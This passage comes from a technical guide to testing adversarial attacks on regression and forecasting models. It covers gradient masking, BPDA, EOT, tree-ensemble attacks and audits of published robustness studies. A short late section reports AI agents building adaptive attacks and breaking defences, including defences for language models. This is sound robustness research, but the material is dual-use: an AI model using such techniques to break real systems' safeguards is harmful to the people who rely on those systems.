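The ResNet-20 trained on clear marks appears perfectly robust even when the attacker can replace the whole image. The other two rows also fail the budget check, because accuracy sometimes rises as the budget grows. These failures occurred because the networks were so confident that the computer rounded their probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly zero. When Mahmood and colleagues computed the loss from the raw class scores instead, accuracy at the full budget fell to zero for all six types of model and both training sets.

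Regression models can have the same fault if they squeeze their output between fixed limits. A sigmoid, for instance, turns any number z into a value s between 0 and 1, and software computes its slope as s(1 − s). At z = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero.

The grey-image argument gives regression a substitute for chance accuracy. Suppose the budget lets the attacker turn every test input into the same input x\*. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 is enough, because every feature can move to 0.5. The model then gives the same output, c = f(x\*), for every test input, so the worst-case error on input i is at least |c − yᵢ|. The root mean square of these differences is smallest when c is the mean of the true outcomes, and it then equals their standard deviation. At this budget, the root mean squared error under attack should therefore be at least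 that standard deviation, whatever the model. Always predicting the mean gives this same error and is the closest regression equivalent to guessing.

A budget of ε = 1 on the same scale allows a stricter test, because the attacker can turn any record into any other. Let M and m be the highest and lowest clean predictions in the test set. From every input, an upward run should reach at least M and a downward run should reach m or lower, since the attacker could copy the record that gave that prediction. The worst-case error on every input is then at least (M − m)/2. If a model's clean predictions run from €100,000 to €900,000, this attack should produce an error of at least €400,000 on every house. If the attacker can't change some features, M and m for each input should come only from records that have the same values for those features.

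At ordinary budgets, the tester can move each input in a straight line towards the record with the highest prediction, as far as the budget allows, and run the model there. An attack that tries to raise the prediction should reach a value at least as high as this one. The check requires one model run per input.

### Models with known answers

The tester can also run the attack on a model whose worst-case error is already known. The simplest choice is a linear model with random coefficients and the same number of features as the real model. The tester substitutes it for the real model and leaves the rest of the attack code unchanged. The error the attack finds should match the exact formula for linear models up to rounding. For the earlier example with coefficients (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1 under ℓ∞, the upward run should return 3.35 and the downward run 2.65. A wrong sign, a faulty projection,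 a budget in the wrong units or too few steps would produce a mismatch.

Linear models are too easy to attack to expose every fault in an attack. Their predictions can move equally far in both directions, so an attack that follows the wrong residual still finds the right answer. The earlier model with two different slopes is a better test of direction, because an attack on squared error usually misses the worst case in its 1,000-feature version. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on models built to be insecure, such as this one. They also recommend removing a defence and checking that the attack succeeds on what remains.

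On the real model, the tester can run the attack with a very small budget ε and compare the change in output with the change the local gradient predicts. Where the output is smooth, this change should be about ε‖∇f(x)‖_q. If the attack achieves much less, either the gradient or the code is wrong.

### Six indicators of failure

Most of these comparisons require a second attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) proposes six indicators that depend mainly on the model's local behaviour and the path of a single attack. The last column of the table adapts them to regression.

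| Problem | Indicator for a classifier | Version for regression |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | The same, for the gradient of f |
| Unstable output | The loss changes by 10% or more on average over 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | The output changes by far more than the gradient predicts |
| Discarded success | The last point fails but an earlier one succeeded | The last output is less extreme than the best one |
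| Unfinished search | At least 1% of the total improvement came in the last 10 steps | The same, for f in each direction |
| Wrong model attacked | The perturbation fools a substitute but not the real model | The error shrinks when the tester runs the full system |
| Stuck search | An unlimited attack fails | An unlimited attack doesn't reach both M and m |

The test for unstable outputs needs the most adjustment. Its formula divides the change in the loss by the loss at the clean input, which may be close to zero for an accurate regression model. If the residual grows from 0.010 to 0.012, the squared error rises by 44%, although the output has barely changed. If the reference value is the model's own clean prediction, the clean loss is zero and the formula is undefined.

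The thresholds need to be recalibrated for regression models as well. For the classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, the average change in the loss was above 40% on models with unstable gradients and about 3% or less on the others, so a 10% threshold separated them easily. The same gap may not exist for a regression model. The test for an unfinished search also fails on short runs. If an attack has only ten steps, as in Nguyen and Raff's experiments, the last ten steps contain all of its improvement and the indicator always triggers. Using the last tenth of the run avoids this. If the output never moves, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which the tester should count as a failure.

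A common programming fault makes attacks discard successful perturbations. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point the attack reached instead of the best one. This hid successful perturbations on 23% of the images in the original attack on one defence.

When a regression model is part of a larger system, it is easy to attack the wrong model without noticing. The attack code might differentiate the network but leave out a step that rounds the inputs or smooths the forecast. The tester should therefore measure the final error on the complete system.

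Pintor and colleagues first check the gradient and the stability of the output on ten inputs, because a problem with either makes a full attack pointless. After the attack, they check whether it discarded a successful input, stopped before the search was finished, or targeted the wrong model. If the attack still fails, they run it on ten inputs with no limit on the size of the perturbation. For the gradient, stability and unlimited-attack checks, they report a problem if even one input is flagged.

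The researchers tested the indicators on seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps cut one defence's accuracy from 48% to zero. Correcting a numerical fault in another evaluation cut accuracy from 95% to 1%. No indicator triggered on two evaluations that the researchers considered sound.

The unlimited attack gave a less clear result on six more recent models. Auto-PGD failed on at least two of the ten images for each model, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes ran unlimited PGD on models from three of the same papers and reduced their accuracy to zero. Some of the failures may therefore be due more to Auto-PGD than to the models. A tester whose unlimited attack fails should try another search before attributing the failure to the model.

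On the two-slope regression model, an attack that follows squared error in the wrong direction triggers none of the first five indicators. The gradient is usable, the output is stable almost everywhere, the last point is the best one, and the search has converged on the right model. The sixth indicator can reveal the fault if the tester requires the attack to reach both extremes, because this attack only goes up.

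### Auditing a study of six forecasting models

Zhang and colleagues attacked six time-series foundation models, which are large models trained on many kinds of series so that they can forecast new ones without further training. The eight datasets cover energy, traffic, cloud computing, weather, sales and births. In the main tests, each model forecasts from the last 128 values of a series. The attacker may change the most recent 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of these values, each by up to ε times the variance of the series, with ε set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The published scores are averages over all 16 combinations of these settings.

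The researchers ran PGD for 300 steps of size 0.05. PGD needs continuous inputs, so they could not use it on Chronos and TabPFN-TS, which sort values into bins. They attacked all six models with SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack), which only queries the model. SimBA tries a set of perpendicular directions in random order. It takes a small step along each and keeps the step if the objective improves. If not, it tries the opposite step, and if that also fails, it moves on.

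The table gives RED, the relative increase in forecast error, for the four models tested against both attacks. The PGD score comes first in each pair.

| Dataset | TimesFM | TimeMoE | UniTS | Moirai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop Seattle | 27.45 / 0.96 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.34 / 0.01 | 1.61 / 0.44 |
| BizITObs-L2C | 14.59 / 1.47 | 0.22 / 0.47 | 0.43 / 0.13 | 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Electricity | 27.25 / 1.45 | 0.19 / 0.37 | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.06 |
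| ETT1 | 32.45 / 1.66 | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.58 / 0.06 | 1.63 / 0.63 |
| Hierarchical Sales | 45.28 / 3.99 | 0.08 / 0.71 | 1.46 / 0.23 | 1.16 / 0.40 |
| Jena Weather | 38.32 / 2.19 | 0.04 / 0.41 | 0.40 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.13 |
| Solar | 48.79 / 3.03 | 0.65 / 1.43 | 0.34 / 0.06 | 1.05 / 0.72 |
| US Births | 30.28 / 3.16 | 0.81 / 1.60 | 0.06 / −0.01 | 0.59 / 0.39 |

Zhang and colleagues' main result is that PGD severely damages TimesFM, with RED ranging from 14.6 to 48.8. On the solar data, the model's error rises to about 50 times its clean error, or roughly 18 times the average solar output. They call the perturbations subtle, but their variance-based budget may allow very large changes. PGD does far more damage than SimBA on every dataset, which suggests that its search is working well.

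Against TimeMoE, by contrast, SimBA beats PGD on all eight datasets. On Hierarchical Sales, SimBA raises the error by 71% and PGD by only 8%. If both attacks had the same budget, PGD missed perturbations that SimBA found with a simple query-only search, so PGD's scores understate TimeMoE's vulnerability.

The paper doesn't fully establish that the budgets were equal. Both attacks use the same 16 nominal settings, and the general procedure passes the same limits to each. But SimBA's update rule doesn't project the perturbation back into the budget, and the appendix bounds only its total ℓ2 length. The matching table for another error measure labels SimBA as wavelet-based, so each direction changes several time steps at once. With a full set of Haar wavelets over 128 time steps, the changes can add up to about 2.3 SimBA steps at a single time step. If one SimBA step equals the whole permitted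 change, the attack could reach about 2.3 times PGD's limit. This might explain the smaller gaps, such as 0.39 against 0.25, but it is a less convincing explanation for the roughly ninefold gap on Hierarchical Sales and the tenfold gap on Jena Weather. Checking the largest change at each time step would show whether SimBA stayed within PGD's limit.

TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each part of the input to a few of many subnetworks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it resists PGD because the gate disrupts the gradients, and they note that it remains vulnerable to black-box attacks. Yet they also present its resistance to PGD as a possible sign of robustness. Based on the comparison with SimBA, part of this resistance probably comes from a weakness in the attack, though the paper does not go that far.

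PGD's settings could also have contributed. The paper doesn't report PGD's starting point or whether it used restarts. If the step stayed at 0.05 in raw units, 300 steps could move a value by at most 15, while a series with a variance of 100 has a budget of 25 to 100. The same PGD was highly effective against TimesFM, so it wasn't broken in general, but settings that suit one model may not suit another. Starting PGD from the best point SimBA found would be a useful test.

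The choice of attack also affects how the models compare. Under PGD alone, TimeMoE has a lower RED than UniTS on five of the eight datasets. If we take the higher of each model's two scores, UniTS has the lower RED on seven, although the difference on Jena Weather is tiny.

Other findings depend on the attack in the same way. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable under PGD, but SimBA showed no clear effect of size. The researchers identified the most recent values as the most sensitive by comparing gradient sizes, which is less reliable when a model's gradients may be misleading. Lengthening the input from 128 to 512 values increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold, but the attacker could change half of the values, so the number of changeable values also grew, from 64 to 256.

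### Targeted scores below zero

Zhang and colleagues also tried to push forecasts towards chosen targets. For these attacks, RED measures how much of the distance to the target the attack removes. An attack that changes nothing scores zero, so an attack that keeps the best point it has tried, including the clean input, should never score below zero.

Many of the published scores are negative. When the target shifted only a quarter of the forecast, PGD scored as low as −3.8 on TimeMoE and −6.2 on UniTS. At those scores, the attacked forecasts were about five and seven times as far from the target as the clean ones.

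The researchers attribute this to the models' smooth forecasts, which make it hard to change one part without disturbing the rest. They also report that raising the budget past a certain point can make targeted attacks less accurate, which they attribute to "oversteering". Smoothness can explain why an attack makes little progress, but not why it scores below zero, which is worse than leaving the input alone. Oversteering describes a search that moved past a good point and didn't return to it. The likely fault is that PGD returned its last point instead of its best one, though the researchers don't say which point they kept.

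SimBA's scores complicate this diagnosis. SimBA accepts only steps that improve its objective, so it should never finish further from the target than it started. Yet it scored as low as −5.1 on UniTS. Even if the search used squared error and the score used absolute error, that mismatch couldn't explain such a low score. Suppose the target shifts a quarter of the forecast by h. The clean forecast's mean absolute distance from the target is h/4, and its root mean squared distance is h/2. If the attack doesn't increase the squared distance, the mean absolute distance can't exceed h/2, so RED can't fall below −1.

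The experiment therefore seems to differ from its published description. The code may have projected the perturbation back into the budget only after the search, or the score may have used a different reference value. Either problem could also have affected PGD, so these scores alone don't prove that PGD discarded its best point. Saving the distance to the target at every step would show where the problem arose.

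### An attack can pass and still be weak

Gomes's tests of the Feature Scatter defence show that an attack can pass these checks and still be weak. The defended classifier kept 71.5% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 67.5% under PGD, so taking more steps made the attack stronger. Doubling the perturbation budget lowered accuracy under PGD to 61.5%, and removing the limit lowered it to zero. The query-only SPSA attack left accuracy at 67.0%, practically the same as PGD. Yet AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39% at the original budget.

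Gomes suspected this defence because the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack was so large. But noticing that gap requires a strong attack, and regression has no standard package like AutoAttack.

In a regression model, a large error might occur only in a tiny region that no nearby gradient points towards. If the region fills a millionth of the permitted space, 10,000 random perturbations have about a 1% chance of hitting it. PGD could beat FGSM, SPSA and random noise, do more damage at larger budgets and converge from every starting point without finding the region. Pintor and colleagues likewise compare their indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

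## Models whose gradients mislead the attack

When a model fails the checks, for example because SPSA finds larger errors than PGD, the tester has to work out what is wrong with the gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three causes of gradient masking and a repair for each.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
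| Broken ("shattered") gradients | An operation in the model has no gradient, or software computes a wrong one | Use a smooth stand-in for that operation when computing the gradient |
| Random ("stochastic") gradients | The model changes at random from run to run | Average the gradient over many runs |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A long or saturated computation shrinks the gradient to almost nothing or makes it enormous | Rewrite the problem so that this computation drops out |

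Athalye and colleagues studied classifiers, but none of these causes depends on class labels. All three can occur in a regression model that was not designed to resist attacks.

### Rounded and tokenised inputs

Suppose a model rounds the temperature to a whole degree and then predicts electricity demand as 50 + 3 × (rounded temperature) megawatts. At 20.2 degrees it predicts 110 megawatts. A tiny change in temperature doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point, even though the prediction at 20.6 degrees is 113 megawatts.

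The repair is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the model from input to output, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of its operations in reverse order. BPDA changes only the backward pass:

1. Run the model forward as it is, including the rounding.
2. On the backward pass, replace the slope of the rounding with the slope of a similar smooth function. Rounding returns almost the number it receives, so the identity function, which has slope 1, will do.
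3. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient and project as usual.
4. Record the output of the real model at the new point.

In the example, the substitute gradient is 3, so an attack with a budget of 0.5 raises the temperature to 20.7 and finds the prediction of 113. The substitute gradient affects only which inputs the attack tries. The tester measures the error on the real model, so the result is a valid lower bound on the worst-case error.

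Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on the forward pass as well as the backward pass made the attack many times weaker or useless. They also note that BPDA often needs more steps, because the direction of each step is only approximate. When a model's output is a staircase function, many useful steps leave it unchanged. Auto-PGD would count these steps as failures and reduce its step size too soon, so a fixed step size may work better.

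Staircases also mislead other tests that rely on gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) uses one to show that CLEVER, a score meant to estimate the size of the smallest damaging perturbation, can be far too high.

Some forecasting models, such as Chronos, sort each input value into a bin and look up a learned list of numbers, called an embedding, for that bin. Thermometer encoding, a defence for image classifiers, similarly turned each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale became 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by replacing each jump in the encoding with a ramp on the backward pass. For a forecasting model, the tester could interpolate between the embeddings of neighbouring bins on the backward pass. This should work if the embeddings change gradually from bin to bin, but training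 doesn't guarantee that they do.

Even ordinary networks have gradients that slightly mislead the attack. A rectified linear unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the gradient, although the perturbation may switch it on. Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM attack on a small image classifier switched 7.7% of these units on or off. One network's accuracy under FGSM fell from 49.7% to 39.7% when they used smooth stand-ins for these units and for max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. Under PGD, whose shorter steps switch fewer units, accuracy fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%.

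### Expert routing

In a mixture of experts such as TimeMoE, the output can jump when the gate switches from one expert subnetwork to another, but the gradient reflects only the experts currently chosen. Suppose the gate uses expert A, which predicts 10 − x, up to x = 0.3, and expert B, which predicts 15, beyond it. With a clean input of 0 and a budget of 0.5, an attack that tries to raise the prediction follows A's gradient left to x = −0.5, where the output is 10.5, and misses the output of 15 to the right of x = 0.3.

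A smooth gate on the backward pass can fix this. Let w = σ((x − 0.3)/0.2) be the weight on expert B, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid. At x = 0, w is about 0.18, and the slope of the weighted prediction is about +2.9 because moving right shifts weight towards the higher prediction. PGD therefore moves right and finds 15. If a model has only a few experts, the tester can instead run one attack per expert, first changing the gate's choice to that expert and then raising the output. Misleading gradients might explain why SimBA beat PGD on TimeMoE, but checking this would require running one of these attacks.

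In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke a classifier defence that works in a related way. The defence keeps the k largest values in each layer and sets the others to zero, so small input changes make the predictions jump. They recommend trying black-box attacks when a loss is hard to differentiate. SPSA, one such attack, can detect these jumps.

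### Saturated outputs

A model that predicts a share, such as a wind farm's output as a fraction of its capacity, often ends in a sigmoid. If z is the value before the sigmoid, the gradient of the output is σ(z)(1 − σ(z))∇z. When z is far from zero, the factor in front of ∇z is nearly zero.

For example, a model for a 100-megawatt farm might have z = 20 + 40x₁ − 20x₂. At the clean input (0, 0), it predicts almost exactly 100 megawatts. The tester looks for an underestimate with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5.

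| Value to minimise | Arithmetic and steps | Final perturbation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 32-bit, sign steps | (0, 0) | 100 MW |
| Output | 64-bit, 100 steps equal to the gradient | (−0.000008, 0.000004) | 100 MW |
| Output | 64-bit, sign steps | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.0045 MW |
| z | 32-bit, sign steps | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.0045 MW |

In 32-bit arithmetic the computed slope is exactly zero, much as in the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues attacked. In 64-bit arithmetic it is about two billionths, which is large enough for steps that use only the gradient's sign but too small for steps proportional to the gradient.

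Attacking z avoids the problem and involves no approximation. The sigmoid always rises with z, so the perturbation that gives the lowest z also gives the lowest output. The same argument covers any final operation that never falls as z rises. For example, if a model replaces negative predictions with zero, the output has zero gradient at z = −3, but an attack on z can still raise it above zero. If a model predicts the logarithm of a price and then takes the exponential, the gradient explodes instead of vanishing, and the tester can attack the logarithm. With several outputs, this method is exact for each output separately but not for their total error.

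Athalye and colleagues instead change the input variable to attack defences that clean an image with a long optimisation, g, before classifying it. They look for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(u)) = h(u), and then search over u. The gradient no longer has to pass through g. One such defence, Defense-GAN, replaces an image with the closest one that a generator network can produce, so the attack can use the generator as h and search over its inputs. This would have beaten perfect cleaning, but Defense-GAN's cleaning was imprecise and altered the attacked images. Athalye and colleagues therefore had to use BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time.

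### Normalised inputs

Many forecasting models subtract the mean of the input series, divide by its standard deviation, and reverse both operations on the forecast. If the code treats the mean and standard deviation as constants on the backward pass, the gradient misses part of the input's effect on the forecast. For example, a model that always forecasts the mean of its input always outputs zero before the normalisation is reversed. The computed gradient is therefore zero, even though raising every input value by ε raises the final forecast by ε. Letting the gradient pass through the mean and standard deviation fixes this.

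A nearly constant series causes a different problem, because dividing by its tiny standard deviation can make the gradient explode. Adding a small constant to the divisor on the backward pass keeps the gradient finite. To detect either fault, the tester can change one input value slightly, run the model again and compare the change in output with the change calculated from the gradient.

### Dropout and ensembles

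Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network. It is mainly a training method, but some regression models keep it on when predicting and use the spread of their outputs to measure uncertainty. Each gradient is then computed on only one random version of the model.

The repair has the name expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attack runs the model k times, computes a gradient each time and follows the average:

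∇E[f_r(x)] = E[∇f_r(x)] ≈ (1/k) (∇f_r₁(x) + … + ∇f_r_k(x)),

where r stands for the random choices in one run. Suppose the gradient for one feature averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. The sign from a single run is right about 58% of the time. Averaging 10 runs raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. Taking many small steps has a similar effect, because the errors partly cancel over the course of the attack.

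Random outputs also make saving the best point unreliable. If the output varies with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 100 runs on the clean input will be about 2.5 above the average. An attack that does nothing would then seem to have moved the output by 2.5, and the result would no longer be a lower bound on the error of the average prediction. The tester should rerun the final perturbation many times with fresh random choices and report the average. Fixing the random seed during the search doesn't help, because the attack may find a perturbation that works only for that seed.

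An ensemble that averages the same networks every time is deterministic. The gradient of its output is the average of its members' gradients, so ordinary PGD works. If the ensemble takes the median instead, the gradient comes only from the network with the middle prediction, and BPDA can substitute the average for the median when computing the gradient.

### Decision trees

Random forests and boosted trees are among the most common regression models for tabular data, and they have no useful gradient. As *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) explains, each tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. The ensemble combines the numbers from all its trees, so its output is constant within each region between thresholds and jumps at the edges.

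Suppose a model adds the outputs of two trees that both use a single feature x. The first tree returns 100 if x < 0.05 and 150 otherwise. The second returns 60 if x < 0.02 and 20 otherwise. The clean input is x = 0, and the attack can change x by at most 0.1.

| Values of x | First tree | Second tree | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 up to 0.02 | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| 0.02 up to 0.05 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
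| 0.05 to 0.1 | 150 | 20 | 170 |

Checking one point in each region gives the exact extremes, 120 and 170. A single large tree is also easy to search completely, because the attack only has to visit the leaves that inputs within the budget can reach. *Treant* (2019) used an exhaustive attack to test decision trees and found it fast enough for its experiments. In ensembles, however, the number of regions grows quickly. Ten features with five thresholds each inside the budget give 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, regions.

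*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear formulas and some variables that must be whole numbers. For regression, each leaf can have a variable that equals 1 if the input reaches that leaf and 0 if it doesn't. The constraints select one leaf per tree and require that a single input can reach all the selected leaves. In the example, this rules out combining 150 with 60. A standard solver then finds the highest and lowest possible sums. If it finishes, the tester has the exact worst-case error, as with a linear model, rather than just a lower bound.

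The solver can be very slow on large ensembles. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) uses a greedy search that changes the leaf in one tree at a time and can be thousands of times faster than the exact method. But a greedy search for the highest output can get stuck. In the example, the only available change from 160 leads to 120, so the search would stop before reaching 170. Starting from several records in the data reduces this risk, and solving a sample of inputs exactly shows how much the greedy search misses.

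Most attacks on trees target binary classifiers, but they need little adaptation for regression. A boosted classifier adds up its leaf values and passes the sum through a sigmoid. An attack on a regressor can use the same search to find a sum above f(x) + τ or below f(x) − τ, instead of one that changes the class.

### How classifier defences failed

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially. The table shows classifier accuracy under attack for some of them.

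| Defence | Cause | Original test | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | broken | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | broken | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression | broken, some also random | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

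The original tests often contained signs that the defences were weaker than they appeared. A black-box attack reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Random resizing was tested against attacks on a few fixed patterns, and an attack on the full range was dismissed as computationally impossible, but averaging gradients over random draws made it practical. Another defence, which randomly dropped units, was tested with only a single gradient step computed from one random draw. Averaging the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced its accuracy to zero.

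Athalye and colleagues could not weaken the claims of the two defences that didn't mask gradients. Both used adversarial training, and the better one kept 47% accuracy. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used to train it was too weak.

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues still wrote that most papers proposing defences soon turned out to be wrong. Researchers responded by more often using adaptive attacks, which a tester designs with full knowledge of the finished defence. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet the same researchers broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, reducing accuracy to substantially below what had been claimed.

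Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the original ones. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an adaptive attack designed for another defence. Some had left out a preprocessing step or relied on one search method when another worked better. For five of the thirteen defences, Tramèr and colleagues highlight the need for a consistent loss, one whose higher values always correspond to a stronger attack. Without this property, even a perfect search can fail. In regression, maximising f and then −f avoids this problem.

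### A defence for optical flow

Similar re-examinations of regression defences seem to be rare. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) re-examines optical flow defences against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that disturb the predicted motion when placed in a scene. Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) finds blocks with steep colour changes and darkens them. Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP) uses a similar detector and fills the marked area with surrounding colours. Earlier work had tested both on systems that recognise actions from optical flow, using patches optimised without knowledge of the defence, but had not tested the flow predictions separately.

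Scheurer and colleagues used BPDA to replace the operations that blocked the gradient. In LGS, the main obstacle was a clipping step that set negative values to zero. Some areas still had no gradient after the replacement, so they added a penalty on steep colour changes within the patch, which pushed it towards patterns that the detector would miss.

They tested seven flow networks and measured how far a patch moved the predictions outside its own area. The defences made every network except FlowNetC less robust, and they also reduced accuracy on clean images. LGS increased the error of one accurate network, GMA, by 156%, because it damaged image details that the network needed.

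This case shows that masking can make a defence for continuous outputs look effective and that BPDA can expose it. It is little evidence of how often regression defences fail. Scheurer and colleagues describe their attacks as the first on optical flow to take a defence into account, so most earlier claims in that field had not been tested this way, and a defence may remain unbroken only because nobody has attacked it properly.

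### Can AI agents build the attacks?

Much of the recent work on adaptive attacks concerns language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) fully or substantially broke twelve defences for these models, and judged adaptive testing in that field to be worse than it had been for adversarial examples a decade earlier.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents can carry out such attacks on defended image classifiers. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 that Google researchers rewrote as exercises. An agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the classifier. The agent breaks a defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on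 the originals.

The benchmark's special-purpose agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the study, it got this far on the 51 defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a useful FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a successful PGD attack | 11 |

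Masked gradients were a major obstacle. In one case the agent replaced a non-differentiable operation with a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave no useful direction. When PGD failed because the gradient pointed the wrong way, the agent never found the right fix. Old code was also a problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow.

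In the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 on its own broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents can probably break more. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed existing ones, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

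None of these results comes from a regression model. Someone testing a regression model can use an agent in the same way, but the agent may find no large error only because it failed to repair the gradient.

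## Attacks on forecasting models

A forecasting model usually takes a fixed number of recent values, called a window, as input and predicts the values that follow. When a new value arrives, the window moves forward one step and the model forecasts again. If the window holds 96 values, each value appears in 96 successive inputs.

Most attacks treat every window as a separate test input. This is a sound stress test because it looks for the largest error in a single forecast. It doesn't describe an attacker who falsifies a record, such as electricity meter readings, because that attacker can give each reading only one false value and has to choose it before later readings exist.

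### When windows contradict each other

Suppose a model extends a straight line through the last two values, so its forecast is 2v_t − v_{t−1}, and an attack may change each value by up to ε. The attack can raise the forecast made at time t by at most 3ε, by adding ε to v_t and subtracting ε from v_{t−1}. One step later, v_t is the older of the two values, so the attack on the new window subtracts ε from it, and the same reading appears as v_t + ε in the first window and v_t − ε in the second.

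If each reading can have only one false value, an attacker who wants every forecast to be too high can do no better than add ε to every reading. This raises each forecast by ε, a third of what the separate attacks achieve. But an attacker who only wants the forecasts to be wrong can add ε to one reading, subtract it from the next, and so on. The forecasts then move alternately up and down by 3ε, as much as under the separate attacks.

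### Temporally unified perturbations

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, build this consistency into the attack. Each time step t has a single perturbation p_t, which appears in every window containing v_t. Its size may not exceed ε|v_t|, and ε is 0.1 in the main tests, so a reading can change by up to 10%. Their algorithm, MI-TGAM, perturbs the whole test series at once:

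1. Start with p_t = 0 at every time step.
2. Cut the altered series into windows and compute the gradient of each window's squared error.
3. For each time step, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Rescale this sum and add it to a running total from earlier rounds, which gives the search momentum.
5. Move each p_t by 1% of v_t in the direction of the total's sign, and cut it back to the budget if necessary.
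6. Repeat from the second step, for ten rounds in all.

A round needs one gradient per window, the same as ordinary PGD. But the sum doesn't always lead to the best shared perturbation. In the straight-line example, if all the clean forecasts are too high by the same small amount, the windows' gradients for v_t are in the proportion +2 to −1. Their sum is positive, so the attack raises every reading, even though the alternating pattern would do more damage.

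The published update multiplies the step by v_t instead of |v_t|, which would move negative readings in the wrong direction. A percentage budget also depends on where the scale has its zero. For example, 10% of 20 °C is 2 degrees, but 10% of the same temperature in kelvin is about 29 degrees.

Su and colleagues tested four kinds of neural network on measurements from electricity transformers (ETT), electricity consumption and road occupancy (Traffic). Each network read 96 values and forecast the next 96. The older attacks computed a perturbation for every window, which could give the same time step conflicting values, so the researchers made them consistent by picking one of those values at random for each time step. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error across the four networks.

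| Dataset | FGSM | PGD | FGSM with momentum, 10 steps | MI-TGAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 6.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity | 8.0% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

MI-TGAM is the strongest attack on all three datasets, but random choice is a weak way to adapt the other attacks. Random choice assembles each window from pieces of up to 96 perturbations that were not designed to work together. Summing the windows' gradients before a single FGSM step would be a fairer baseline. On one network and dataset, MI-TGAM was already close to full strength after one round, so most of its advantage there probably came from summing the gradients rather than from running more rounds.

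To measure the cost of consistency, the researchers also let the older attacks give each window its own perturbation. These are the increases in mean squared error for TimesNet, a convolutional network, on the Traffic data:

| Attack | Separate perturbation per window | One perturbation per time step |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on squared error | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| PGD on squared error | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| FGSM on absolute error | 103.7% | 3.2% |
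| FGSM on the forecast itself, up or down | 105.3% | 1.2% |
| MI-TGAM | – | 15.5% |

Reporting the 105% as the harm from a falsified record would overstate what anyone has shown to be possible. The 15.5%, though, is only a lower bound on the harm from a consistent record. In the first column, the strongest attack pushes the forecast itself, in a direction that a trained classifier picks for each window. This fits the earlier advice to maximise or minimise the output instead of a loss.

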